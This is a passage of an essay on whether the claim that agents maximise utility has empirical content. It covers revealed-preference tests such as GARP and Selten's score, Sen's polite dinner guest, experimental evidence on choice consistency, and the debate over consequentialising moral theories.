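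The economist Joan Robinson thought the concept of utility was circular. The textbook she wrote with John Eatwell introduces utility as "the characteristic of commodities which makes individuals want to buy them", and adds that individuals buy commodities to enjoy utility in consuming them. Naked Capitalism's *Joan Robinson's "Introduction to Modern Economics"* (2014) quotes the passage as an example of what she called metaphysical reasoning. On this account, people buy bread because it has utility, and we know it has utility because they buy it.

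The circularity is a problem if utility is supposed to explain the purchase, but not if the word merely records that people prefer having the bread to keeping the money. Such a record can still rule out some behaviour. If a shopper's tastes stay the same and she buys only bread when rice costs no more, she shouldn't buy only rice on another day at the same prices, unless she is indifferent between them. But if we can treat "bread on Monday" and "bread on Tuesday" as different goods, or say that her tastes changed overnight, any series of purchases is consistent with maximising.

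In *Economic Philosophy*, Robinson set out to understand how metaphysical propositions "without any logical content" can still influence what people think and do. The statement that everyone maximises utility may persuade a listener that people are selfish or calculating, though neither follows from it.

### A common language

A defender can accept all of this and still value the universal description. Coordinates don't explain why the church stands where it does in the town, but a surveyor can use them to compare positions and calculate distances. Utility functions could be useful in a similar way. If we describe several agents in the same form, we can ask how their functions differ, what happens when we combine two of them, or which restrictions on a function produce which kinds of behaviour. Dewey's value-learners are an example, because we can't design an agent that is uncertain which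 utility function to use until we can write down many possible ones.

This defence works best when the function is simpler than the behaviour. A formula such as "area preserved in square metres, plus pounds divided by ten million" is short but covers any number of plans, and a reader can see what would change if the committee cared more about money. The trivial function is slightly longer than the record of behaviour, because stating it means stating the record and then translating it into ones and zeros. Every agent can be described with such a function, which is convenient for proving general theorems but is not a reason to describe a particular agent that way.

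Piper's conclusions leave room for the modest version of the defence. She argues that if maximising utility is a final end that outranks all of a person's other ends, it must be either vacuous or limited in scope. Part of her reasoning is that ranking maximising above other ends treats it as something a person could have done without, which its supposed universality rules out. This reasoning would not apply to someone who regards maximising as a way of describing choices rather than as an end. Piper herself allows that an observer could use maximising as a criterion for identifying and evaluating rational action.

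Someone whose choices can be described as maximising a function can still deny that the function captures what she cares about. *Puzzles for Some*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a decision rule under which someone may accept one gamble and refuse the next, even though the next is strictly better. The post grants that some combination of probabilities and utilities would fit any such choice, but denies that the choices must therefore express an attitude to expected payoffs. This leaves open whether the rule is good. A critic who thinks it is foolish to refuse the better gamble needs an argument about gambles, because the function that fits the refusal also ranks refusing as the best option.

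The same applies to the economist who was tempted to tell the committee that it must have a price for the graveyard. Suppose the committee would refuse any offer, however large. The recipe assigns 1 to every history in which it refuses and 0 to every history in which it sells. The committee maximises this number by refusing, so it can be described as a maximiser even though it has no price.

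## Fixing the outcomes so that maximising can fail

The trivial utility function fits any behaviour because no two choices share an outcome. If we fix the outcomes before seeing the choices, and the same outcomes turn up in several choices, some behaviour fits no utility function. With only a few options, we can count how much behaviour this rules out.

### Counting the patterns

Suppose we ask someone to pick one option from each pair among the hall, the ruin and the flats, and one from all three together. She has two possible picks from each of the three pairs and three from the full set, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns. A person who follows a strict ranking (one without ties) always picks the highest-ranked option available. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict rankings, and each gives a different pattern, because the picks from the pairs reveal the whole ranking. So 6 of the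 24 patterns fit a strict ranking.

The other 18 patterns fail in one of two ways. Two of the eight ways of picking from the pairs form a cycle, as under the two-out-of-three rule, and no ranking fits a cycle, whatever is picked from the full set. With three possible picks from the full set, this gives 2 × 3 = 6 patterns. In the other 12, the picks from the pairs give a ranking, but the pick from the full set is one of the two options not ranked first.

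With four options there are six pairs, four sets of three and one set of four. That makes 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 64 × 81 × 4 = 20,736 patterns, of which only 24 fit, one for each strict ranking. The share that fits is therefore one in 864, down from one in four with three options. With five options, only 120 of about 310 billion patterns fit.

We have to exclude ties, because a constant function would otherwise fit all 24 patterns.

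We can check whether a pattern of choices fits some ranking without trying every ranking. If she picks an option from some set, she must also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. If she meets this condition, some ranking always fits her choices. That ranking puts her pick from the full set first, her pick from what remains second, and so on. The highest-ranked member of any set was her pick from a set that included all the other members, so by the condition she picks it here too.

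Suppose each outcome now includes the set it was chosen from. There are then nine outcomes instead of three, two for each pair and three for the full set, and each belongs to only one set. Whatever she picks, we can rank her four picks above the other five outcomes. That ranking reproduces her choices, so all 24 patterns fit some ranking.

### The polite guest

Sen described a dinner guest who likes cake but is too polite to take the largest slice, so he takes the second largest. Offered a small and a medium slice, he takes the small one. If a large slice is also offered, he takes the medium one. If he is offered only the large slice and one of the others, he takes the other.

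He chooses from the pairs like someone who wants as little cake as possible, but such a person would take the small slice from the plate of three. The guest's pattern is therefore one of the 18 that fit no ranking of the slices. Economists call his choices menu-dependent, because whether he takes the small or the medium slice depends on what else is on the plate.

Yet the guest seems sensible. A natural response is that describing the outcome as "a medium slice" leaves out something he cares about. If he takes the largest slice on the plate, everyone else gets less than he does. Suppose we score the small, medium and large slices 1, 2 and 3, and subtract 5 if he leaves only smaller ones. On the plate of two, the small slice scores 1 and the medium −3. On the plate of three, the scores are 1, 2 and −2. He takes the highest-scoring slice both times, and the same function fits his other two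 choices.

This redescribes the outcome, but it adds much less than including the whole plate would, and we can use it to predict what the guest will choose from new plates. If the host puts out two large slices, taking one still leaves another just as big, so nothing is subtracted and he should take it. A guest who habitually avoided the biggest size would take the medium slice instead. We could not predict the choice here from scores attached to whole plates, because the new plate would need new scores. We could also have the host serve the cake herself. If the guest is delighted to be handed the large slice, taking it is probably what bothers him.

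The redescription does let more patterns of choice count as maximising, 10 instead of 6. On these plates, the small slice is never the biggest and the large slice always is, so only the medium slice comes in two versions, greedy when it is the biggest and modest when it isn't. The greedy version appears only alongside the small slice, and the guest can rank those two either way. The other three plates involve the small slice, the modest medium slice and the large slice. The six rankings of these give only five patterns, because both rankings that put the large slice first lead the guest to take it from all three plates. That makes 2 × 5 = 10 patterns in total. A guest who takes the large slice when it is paired with either of the others, but the medium slice when all three are there, still doesn't fit any ranking.

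### Which differences count

Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care about being greedy at someone else's table, so whether a slice is the last large one can be part of the outcome. A committee member who uses the two-out-of-three rule will find it harder to remove the cycle in her choices this way. She would have to explain why getting the hall after rejecting the ruin is a different outcome from getting it after rejecting the flats. Either way, the building would be just as beautiful, its foyer would cover the same graves, and it would cost the same to run. Unless she can give a reason for caring which plan was rejected, the hall counts as one outcome, and her choices don't maximise anything.

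The obvious objection is that this puts a theory of value into the definition of maximising. Two people could agree on everything the guest did and thought, and still disagree about whether he maximises, because only one of them thinks table manners are worth caring about. "Maximise" is then not a purely formal notion that people with different values can apply in the same way.

I think the objection describes the rule correctly, but it is hard to do without some judgement about which differences count. If we let each person decide, the committee member can say that she cares what the alternative was, and her cycle disappears. If we agree with David Hume that no preference is contrary to reason, Broome's rule never requires us to treat two outcomes as the same, and all 24 patterns fit a ranking again. So someone who thinks that a rational person's choices must fit a ranking, and wants this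 requirement to rule out some patterns of choice, has to accept limits on what it is rational to care about.

A consequentialist has less reason to worry, since her theory is already a theory of value. A hedonist who ranks the hall above the flats cannot say that the hall became a different outcome when the ruin was withdrawn, unless someone's pleasure or pain also changed. Her theory determines which outcomes count as different, so we can check whether her verdicts fit a ranking of them. This works only if she commits to a list of relevant features before she sees where her verdicts lead.

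If the aim is prediction, people need only care about a difference, whether or not they should, but we need evidence that they care. Bart Wilson, writing for Econlib in 2013, complained that economists often have none. He cited one experiment in which 67 per cent of people chose $25 for themselves and $15 for somebody else over $40 for themselves and nothing for the other person. In another, of very different design, 97 per cent kept $40 rather than give any of it away. Behavioural economists respond to such results by adding terms for fairness, altruism or guilt to the utility function.

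Wilson mainly criticised an experiment by Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening, in which people often gave up money to keep the authority to choose a project. The three economists inferred that being overruled gave people "disutility". Wilson pointed out that nobody would say a shopper buys an apple because being without one gives her disutility. In his view, no criterion independent of the act could establish that the disutility exists.

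Wilson is right about a single choice, where the extra term only restates what the person did, but the guest's case suggests that he is wrong in general. We inferred the penalty for greed from one plate, and it might not have fitted the three others. Similarly, someone could test the proposed disutility by keeping the money the same and varying the chance of being overruled. If people gave up just as much when nobody could overrule them, the disutility would not explain their behaviour.

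### Restricting the functions

We can also restore content to the claim that a person maximises by limiting which functions are allowed. Suppose the outcomes are sums of money. If any function of the sum is allowed, she may assign very different values to £1, £1.01 and £1.02, and her choices can't be inconsistent as long as no sum appears in two of them. If the function may also depend on the date, she can take £2 over £1 today and £1 over £2 tomorrow and still be maximising. If we allow only functions that rise with the amount of money and ignore the date, she fails to maximise whenever she takes the smaller sum.

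The cake gives a scale of restrictions:

| What the function may depend on | Patterns that fit, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Size, with bigger always better | 1 |
| Size, with one best size and slices worse the further they are from it on either side | 4 |
| Size, in any way | 6 |
| Size, and whether only smaller slices remain | 10 |
| Size, and everything else on the plate | 24 |

The second row excludes the two rankings that put the medium slice last. Further down the table, we can infer less about what a guest will take from knowing that he maximises *some* function of the permitted kind.

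Whether a class of functions has content also depends on what the agent can do. If a hospital maximises the number of lives saved, that restricts how it allocates surgeons but not what colour it paints the canteen. Even a bizarre class can be restrictive in some circumstances. Suppose someone cares only about the denominator of her bank balance, written as a fraction in its lowest terms. We could predict almost nothing about how she will spend an ordinary afternoon, but if she had to choose which of several fractions to multiply her balance by, we could predict her choice.

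A restriction on the class of functions needs a defence, just as a description of outcomes does. "Bigger is always better", for example, is a substantive claim about the guest, and it is false. If we choose the class only after watching him eat, we repeat the Texas sharpshooter's mistake of drawing the target after shooting.

### Testing shoppers

When economists apply these ideas to purchases, they usually define the outcome as the quantities of each good in the basket, leaving out the date, the prices and the shopper's mood. They also rule out the constant function by excluding satiation, which means that for any basket there is a slightly different one that the shopper would like better.

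Suppose two shoppers each spend £12 on bread and rice on each of two days:

| | Day 1: loaf £1, bag of rice £2 | Day 2: loaf £2, bag of rice £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 loaves, 5 bags | 5 loaves, 2 bags |
| Ben | 8 loaves, 2 bags | 2 loaves, 8 bags |

On day 1, Ann could have bought her day 2 basket for £9 and had £3 left over, so she apparently prefers the day 1 basket. But on day 2 she could have bought the day 1 basket for £9, and she chose the day 2 basket instead. No non-satiated utility function of bread and rice fits both purchases. Ben's choices are consistent, because each of his baskets would have cost £18 on the other day.

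With more than two purchases, the preferences can also conflict through a chain. The general test is the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes how to apply it in three steps. The first is to list, for each purchase, the other baskets the shopper could have afforded. The second is to add the comparisons that follow by transitivity. The third is to check that, if basket A comes out at least as good as basket B, the shopper never bought B when A was cheaper.

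Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this test is exact for any finite list of purchases. A non-satiated utility function fits the purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP. His method is to look for a utility number *U* for each purchase, and a positive number *λ* for what an extra pound was worth to the shopper at the time, such that for any two purchases *s* and *t*:

*U*ₜ − *U*ₛ ≤ *λ*ₛ × (cost of basket *t* at the prices of *s*, minus the amount spent at *s*)

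For Ann, these conditions require *U*₁ − *U*₂ ≤ −3*λ*₂ and *U*₂ − *U*₁ ≤ −3*λ*₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible because both *λ*s are positive. For Ben, we can set both *U*s to 0 and both *λ*s to 1. One function that fits his purchases is then the cost of a basket at day 1 prices or at day 2 prices, whichever is lower.

This function comes from Ben's behaviour, as the trivial one would, but his purchases also limit what he can buy next if he is to stay consistent. Suppose that on day 3 loaves and bags cost £1 each and he has £10. He could buy eight loaves and two bags, the basket he bought on day 1 for £12. Buying nine loaves and one bag instead would contradict that earlier choice, because on day 1 he could have had them for £11. To remain consistent, he must buy between two and eight loaves, so his first two purchases rule out 40 per cent of the ways he could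 spend the £10.

Researchers can also test narrower classes of functions. In one class, a shopper with twice the money, at the same prices, buys twice as much of everything. In another, her ranking of baskets of food doesn't depend on, say, what clothes she has. As Crawford and De Rock point out, if purchases satisfy GARP but fail a narrower test, the extra restriction is at fault, not the assumption of a consistent ranking. Some restrictions rule out no additional patterns of purchases. If any non-satiated function fits the purchases, so does a continuous, increasing one on which extra goods never become more valuable as the shopper gets more of them, so no list of purchases of this kind could refute that last assumption separately.

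### Would a random shopper pass?

Passing such a test means little if nearly everyone would pass. One way to check is to ask how well a shopper with no preferences would do.

Gary Becker considered such shoppers in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces later work back to him. In 1987 Stephen Bronars measured how often a shopper would fail revealed-preference tests if she picked at random from all the combinations of goods that use up her budget.

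A shopper who buys at random would seldom fail the two-day test. She fails only if she buys fewer than four loaves on day 1 and fewer than four bags of rice on day 2. Since she could buy up to twelve of each on those days, each happens a third of the time and both happen a ninth of the time, so she passes in 8 cases out of 9.

Some tests are much easier to pass by chance than others. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people make decisions one at a time or together, lists the chance that random choices would pass each of its tests. The chances range from 43 per cent to about one in ten million.

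Reinhard Selten's score takes this into account by subtracting the share of all possible behaviour that would pass from the share of people who do pass. Suppose 95 per cent of shoppers pass the two-day test, which 89 per cent of possible behaviour would pass. The score is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06, so the theory has done barely better than chance. If only 60 per cent pass a test that 5 per cent of possible behaviour would pass, the score is 0.55, a much better result. The trivial utility function always scores 1 − 1 = 0.

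The score is also one way to judge a redescription. Suppose that 40 of 100 dinner guests fit some strict ranking of slices by size, and 70 fit once we distinguish greedy from modest slices. The score rises from 0.40 − 6/24 = 0.15 to 0.70 − 10/24 = 0.28, so the distinction is worth making. If we also include the whole plate in the description of each slice, all 100 guests fit, but the score falls to 1 − 24/24 = 0. The score measures how well a description predicts the guests' choices, so it doesn't settle whether they are right to care about greed.

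Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's score to household purchases recorded in a panel survey. In the working-paper version (2010), they describe the survey as a large and nationally representative sample of Spanish consumers, covering a broad range of goods. They noted that when households pass, it may be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that almost anything would pass. They concluded that allowing for how easy the test is to pass can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

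Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that a wider range of goods makes the test easier to pass, even though the shopper has more to keep track of. In their example with two budgets, about 82 per cent (40/49) of possible behaviour passes when there are two goods, and about 95 per cent when there are three. For a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying.

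This is because a shopper can be inconsistent only if she could have afforded a basket at prices that were, on average across goods, higher than those she paid for it. That requires her to have concentrated her spending on the goods that were cheaper at those other prices. With hundreds of goods, few ways of dividing her spending are that concentrated, just as few long runs of coin tosses are almost all heads. Crawford and Tian found that the effect was large in simulations based on supermarket scanner data, and that better designs could slow the loss of content but not prevent it.

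Their theorem holds the number of purchases fixed, and a longer record gives a shopper more chances to contradict herself. In separate work on scanner data, Crawford (2026) puts the average cost of poor decisions at around half of households' day-to-day budgets. But calling these decisions poor assumes that the households' tastes did not change over the period.

### Harder tests

Experimenters can make random behaviour easier to detect by choosing the budgets themselves. In *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*, Hammond and Traub (2012) drew new budget lines through baskets the person had already chosen, just as Ben's day 3 budget passes through both of his earlier baskets. They gave 41 students 16 groups of investment choices, with up to three stages in each group. Only 49 per cent of the students satisfied GARP exactly.

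Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online, each time dividing points between a blue and a red account along a budget line the computer drew at random. Giving up a point in one account therefore usually added more or less than one point to the other. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely. At the end, the computer selected one of the 25 rounds and paid the person 25 cents for each point earned in it.

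Only 269 people, or 22.8 per cent, had no violations of GARP. But all 25,000 random choosers that Choi and colleagues simulated had at least one, so Selten's score is about 0.23. This is much better than the 0.06 in the two-day example, even though 95 per cent passed there.

An exact test treats a slip of the mouse and a serious contradiction alike, so the researchers also measured how serious the violations were. Their index is the largest fraction to which every budget can be reduced so that no inconsistency remains. Ann's index is 9/12 = 0.75, because her purchases stop conflicting once we suppose that each day she could afford only what cost £9 or less. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881 and the random choosers 0.659. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the random choosers. Most participants were therefore much closer to maximising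 than random choice would have made them, though few maximised perfectly.

A low score does not prove that someone had no goal. Choi and colleagues mention errors in calculation, simple rules of thumb and hidden influences on preferences as possible causes. A hidden influence does not lower the score if it stays the same throughout. But if it changes between rounds, as the expectations of Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper may, a person can maximise a function of points and expectations without maximising any function of points alone.

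A perfect score also doesn't show that the goal makes sense. Twenty-nine people put all or nearly all their points in the same account almost every time. That maximises the number of points in, say, the blue account, but it often means buying the more expensive points when cheaper ones were just as likely to pay. To catch such cases, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the colours swapped, and tested the two sets together. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This stricter test in effect applies Broome's rule, because it treats two outcomes that differ only in the colour of the account as the same, on the assumption that nobody has reason to care about the colour. The test is more demanding because it relies on this judgement about what matters, which few people would dispute.

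People who chose more consistently in the experiment also tended to have more wealth. Among 517 households, a consistency index one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the finances was associated with about 18 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. The figure ranged from 15 to 19 per cent across specifications. Choi and colleagues took this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions.

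Later results make that interpretation doubtful. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found that such scores have low reliability, and replicated this in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) reports no correlation between people's consistency in experiments and in their supermarket purchases, although scores from different experiments were moderately correlated. So even if a person comes close to maximising a function of points in two accounts, this is little evidence that she does the same when she buys groceries.

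## Recasting moral theories as maximising the good

The polite guest's choices fitted no ranking of slices until we described the slices more fully, and philosophers do something similar with whole moral theories. Many theories consist of duties, rights or prohibitions rather than a ranking of outcomes. To consequentialise such a theory is to find a ranking on which the acts with the best outcomes are exactly the acts the theory permits. Several philosophers think they can do this for every plausible theory. If they are right, someone who keeps her promises whatever the consequences is maximising the good, and it is unclear whether "maximise the good" excludes anything.

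### The recipe

The usual method comes from James Dreier, whose 1993 description Brown quotes. One takes the features of an act that the theory treats as relevant and builds them into the consequences. For a ban on promise-breaking, it goes like this:

1. Count the breach as part of the outcome. The outcome then includes everything that would be the case if Abe acted, and not just what his act causes. If breaches make outcomes worse, Abe should keep his promise even when breaking it would produce just as much pleasure.
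2. Make the ranking relative to the agent. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two breaches are worse than one, so a ranking that everyone shares would tell him to break it. If the theory forbids this, Abe's ranking has to put one breach by Abe below two breaches by other people.
3. Make it relative to the time as well, if necessary. Breaking a promise today might save Abe from breaking two next year. If the theory forbids that too, his ranking today must treat today's breach as worse than both later ones.
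4. Choose the weight. If other goods can outweigh a promise, the breach carries a limited penalty. If the ban is absolute, it has lexical priority, so Abe compares outcomes first by whether he is now breaking a promise, and considers everything else only to break ties.

Broken promises come in whole numbers, so real numbers can represent the ranking in step 4 if they can represent everything else Abe cares about. The same was true when the committee counted the graveyard in whole square metres. In both cases, real numbers can't represent the ranking once there is risk.

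The case of Abe, Bert and Carl comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, which also describes a more general version of the recipe. Douglas Portmore calls this version the "Footian procedure", after the philosopher Philippa Foot. It ranks the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative the theory forbids. Applying it doesn't require knowing why the theory forbids an act. The procedure resembles the trivial utility function, except that it uses a record of right acts rather than actual ones.

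### "The good" as a theoretical term

Brown argues that the recipe fails for some theories, even on definitions that make consequentialising as easy as possible. He first questions what the recipe achieves. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue, and he builds a blue replica next door, your house is still red. Similarly, someone who thinks lying is wrong need not think that lies make the world worse. A ranking that matches her verdicts seems to give us a second theory and leave hers unchanged.

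Brown's solution is to treat "the good" as a theoretical term, a name for whatever has the properties a theory attributes to it. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" this way, for the substance they thought burning bodies release. "The good" then names whatever people ought to maximise, where maximising it is necessary and sufficient for acting rightly. If maximising some ranking yields the same verdicts about lying as someone's theory, her theory implies that this ranking is the good, whatever she calls it.

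Consequentialism now amounts to the claim that the thing that ought to be maximised ought to be maximised. This claim can be false, even though it sounds like a tautology, because a sentence about "the" thing of some kind is true only if there is exactly one such thing. For example, the claim that burning releases the substance that burning releases is false because there is no such substance. So a moral theory is incompatible with consequentialism if it implies that nothing ought to be maximised, or that several things ought to be.

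### Three conditions

Brown represents a moral theory by the permissions it gives. For each agent, and each finite set of possible worlds that the agent might choose from, the theory permits some of the worlds and forbids the rest. It is consequentialist if the permitted worlds are always the best available on exactly one complete, transitive ranking. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions taken together:

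- Agent neutrality: any two agents with the same options have the same permissions.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always permitted.
- Dominance: if one option is permitted and another forbidden when both are available, the second is forbidden whenever the first is available.

A theory that maximises one ranking meets all three conditions. Which options are best doesn't depend on who is choosing, a finite set always has a best option, and an option that is worse than another in one set is worse in every set that contains both.

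For the converse, we construct a ranking from the theory's verdicts on pairs of options. We count one option as at least as good as another if the theory permits choosing it when those are the only two available. By agent neutrality, the ranking doesn't depend on who is choosing. Because there are no dilemmas, the theory permits at least one option in each pair, so the ranking is complete.

Suppose the ranking isn't transitive. Say the theory permits the hall against the ruin and the ruin against the flats, but forbids the hall against the flats. The flats must be permitted in that last pair, so by dominance the hall is forbidden whenever the flats are available, including when all three options are. The ruin must also be forbidden among the three, because if it were permitted while the hall was forbidden, dominance would forbid the hall against the ruin. The flats must be forbidden too,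 since otherwise dominance would forbid the ruin against the flats. All three options are then forbidden, which is a dilemma, so the ranking must be transitive.

The ranking must also give the right verdicts on larger sets. If an option is forbidden in a larger set, something else there is permitted, and by dominance the forbidden option also loses to that alternative when only those two are available. If an option is permitted in the larger set, it can't lose to any other member in a pair, because dominance would then forbid it in the larger set too. So the permitted options are exactly the highest-ranked ones. This is the only ranking that works, because the verdicts on pairs determine every comparison.

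### Rights and dilemmas

Theories of rights often violate agent neutrality. Robert Nozick held that rights are side constraints, meaning people must not violate them even to reduce the total number of violations. Suppose in one world Abe violates a right and Bert doesn't, while in another Bert does and Abe doesn't. If Abe must choose between these worlds, he ought to choose the second, and if Bert must, he ought to choose the first. They have the same options but different permissions, so no single ranking of worlds can account for both choices.

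This result assumes that any agent could face any set of worlds, which Brown admits is unrealistic. Nobody can choose a world in which he never existed, for example. If we considered only choices that people could really face, perhaps no world open to Abe would also be open to Bert. Agent neutrality would then exclude nothing, and one shared ranking might fit even a theory of side constraints. Describing each slice of cake by its whole plate had the same effect.

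Absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition. Suppose Abe has carelessly promised to be in two cities at noon. If breaking a promise is always wrong, everything he can do is wrong. The recipe's lexical ranking doesn't match this verdict, because it permits whichever option breaks the fewest promises. Dreier accepts that consequentialists can't accommodate such dilemmas, but argues that any theory that allows them is implausible.

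Martin Peterson suggests a cyclic ranking instead. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, then each option is outranked by another, and all three are forbidden. This gives the right verdict for three options but not for two, because two outcomes can't each be better than the other. No numerical function can represent a cycle either, so although the theory might still be consequentialist in a loose sense, it doesn't require maximising anything.

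### Good enough

Some consequentialists reject the demand for the best. On satisficing views, which Michael Slote has defended, an act can be permissible although another would have had a better outcome, provided its own outcome is good enough. Whether this is a disguised form of maximising depends on what "good enough" means. Compare the 80 per cent rule from earlier, which judges options against the best available, with one that sets a fixed threshold of 80 and requires the best option when nothing reaches it:

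| Well-being produced by the options | Permitted by the 80 per cent rule | Permitted by the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 100, 120 | 100, 80, 120 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 100, 80 | 100, 80 |
| 60, 50 | 60, 50 | 60 |

The first two rows in the middle column are Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance. In the first row, 100 is permitted and 80 is forbidden, so 100 would have to be better than 80. In the second, both are permitted, so they would have to be equally good. No complete ranking can meet both requirements. On Brown's definition, someone who accepts the 80 per cent rule must therefore say that there is no such thing as the good, though she may well think that well-being is good in the ordinary sense of the word.

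The fixed-threshold theory, by contrast, maximises the smaller of an option's value and the threshold *T*. With *T* at 80, the options score 80, 80 and 80 in the first row, 80, 80 and 60 in the second, and 60 and 50 in the third. In every row, the permitted options are those with the highest score. This works for any threshold. If some options reach *T*, they all score *T* and the rest score less. If none does, each option's score is its value, so the best option scores highest. A theory that instead permitted *anything* when no option reached the threshold would maximise a function equal to 1 at or above *T* and 0 below it.

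But on the capped scale, 120 is no better than 80. Most satisficers would say that 120 *is* better, and that people just aren't obliged to choose it. The function matches their view of which choices are permissible, but not their view of which outcomes are better.

Dominance also fails in a theory that lets people sacrifice their own interests. Under Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism, as Brown states it, an act is permissible if it produces the most well-being in total, or the most for everyone except the agent. Suppose three options give the agent and one other person well-being of (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), with the agent's listed first. When all three are available, the first has the highest total and the first two are best for the other person, so the third is forbidden. If we remove the first option, the other two have equal totals, and the third becomes permissible.

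The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts this theory as consequentialist, because it allows permissions to depend on two rankings. It makes the same allowance for a theory that also lets people favour themselves. Suppose two tablets would relieve either your moderate pain or the equally bad pain of two strangers, because you have built up a tolerance and need both. One score counts only other people's well-being, so giving the tablets away wins by 2 to 0. The other counts everyone's, with yours multiplied by ten, so taking them wins by 10 to 2. Each act comes first on one score, so both are permissible. The choice of ten looks arbitrary, and Portmore has tried to replace it with something better justified. Whether to call such a theory consequentialist is partly a matter of definition, but it doesn't maximise one quantity.

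Scalar consequentialists go further and deny that acts are right or wrong, permissible or impermissible. They hold only that acts are better or worse according to their outcomes. Brown's theorem doesn't apply to this view, because there are no permissions for a ranking to match. The committee could still number the hall, the ruin and the flats 3, 2 and 1, and a scalar consequentialist could tell it that building the hall would be best, but she would not say that it must do so. An evaluation can therefore be consequentialist and have a numerical representation without requiring anyone to maximise anything.

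### Good relative to whom?

The second step of the recipe gives each person a separate ranking, which seems to conflict with the idea of a single good. Brown considers a way round this. Two runners who both want to win share a goal in one sense, although different results would satisfy them. In the same way, we might say that everyone ought to maximise the good relative to themselves. Formally, we rank pairs of a world and a person, and Abe considers only the pairs that include Abe.

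Brown objects that if one such ranking fits a theory, many do, so there isn't exactly one ranking that people ought to maximise. Nobody's choice depends on how a pair that includes Abe compares with a pair that includes Bert, so we can rearrange those comparisons freely. He concludes that agent-relative theories give each of us a different thing to maximise. This seems a fair description of them, though perhaps not a serious objection. The extra comparisons between Abe's pairs and Bert's are no more of a problem than the arbitrary zero on a utility scale, and a consequentialiser could use a separate ranking for each person.

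It is harder to say what these rankings measure. Mark Schroeder objects that he understands "good" and "good for", but not "good relative to". When Abe keeps his promise while Bert and Carl break theirs, the result may be worse both overall and for Abe. Portmore responds by ranking outcomes by what the agent has most reason to prefer. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two groups of drowning people, and a father's daughter is in the slightly smaller group. The father may reasonably prefer that the rescuer save her group, while accepting that the rescuer ought to save the larger one. In this case, at least, we can judge what he should prefer without first deciding what anyone should do.

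Howard (2022), in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, tries to keep a single ranking for everyone. The problem for such a ranking is easiest to see in a case with three people. Hans, Franz and Jens can each prevent the other two from killing, but only by killing someone himself. Suppose that killing is forbidden even for this purpose, and that more killing is always worse. Then:

- Killings by Jens and Franz are better than one by Hans, because Hans must not kill to prevent them.
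- One killing by Hans is better than killings by Hans and Franz, because it is fewer.
- Killings by Hans and Franz are better than one by Jens, because Jens must not kill to prevent them.
- One killing by Jens is better than killings by Jens and Franz, because it is fewer.

These verdicts form a cycle. Howard avoids it by distinguishing outcomes according to how the agent thinks of them. Lois Lane has reason to phone Superman and not Clark Kent for help, although they are the same man, because she expects different things of them. When Hans considers killing, he thinks "I kill". Nobody else can think of Hans in that way, so Jens can only think "Hans kills". If these are different outcomes, "I kill" as Hans thinks it is never among Jens's options. We can then put all the first-personal killings at the bottom of one ranking, and by that ranking each of the three should refrain from killing.

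This is another redescription. Howard points out that we can always replace a difference between rankings with a difference between the things ranked, and that the two descriptions are logically equivalent. He thinks there is a philosophical gain, because "good" keeps its ordinary meaning. But a killing is then worse under the description "I kill" than under "Hans kills", even when both describe the same event. Howard grants that this is odd and argues only that it is coherent. The redescription also doesn't give Brown exactly one ranking, because nobody ever chooses between Hans's "I kill" and Jens's, so a ranking that put one above the other would produce the same verdicts.

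### Three reasons to consequentialise

People recast theories for different reasons, and an objection to one project may not affect another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes earnest, notational and pragmatic consequentialisers. Earnest consequentialisers, such as Portmore, are drawn to the idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best outcome, but cannot accept that people may kill or break promises whenever it would do slightly more good, so they want to keep the idea and change how outcomes are ranked. Notational consequentialisers, such as Dreier, think that a theory and its recast version are the same theory in different words, just as 100°C and 212°F are the same temperature. Pragmatic consequentialisers want to use tools designed for rankings, and needn't believe in the rankings they construct.

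In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder (2017) points out that the first two positions are incompatible. If the recast theory is more attractive than the original, they must be different theories. And if "best" just means "most worthy of choice", the idea that attracts earnest consequentialisers, that people may do what is best, is trivial.

Dreier supports the notational view with an example about equality. One person says that equality makes an outcome better. Another says that it doesn't, but that producing equality helps make an act right. If equality always affects their verdicts in the same way, it is hard to say what they disagree about. Schroeder replies that other theories have parts that work in quite different ways. Nozick considered a view on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings, but never use one human being for the benefit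 of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and people can trade one creature's gain against another's loss, whereas the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this view therefore has a reason to call happiness "goodness" but not to call compliance with the constraint that.

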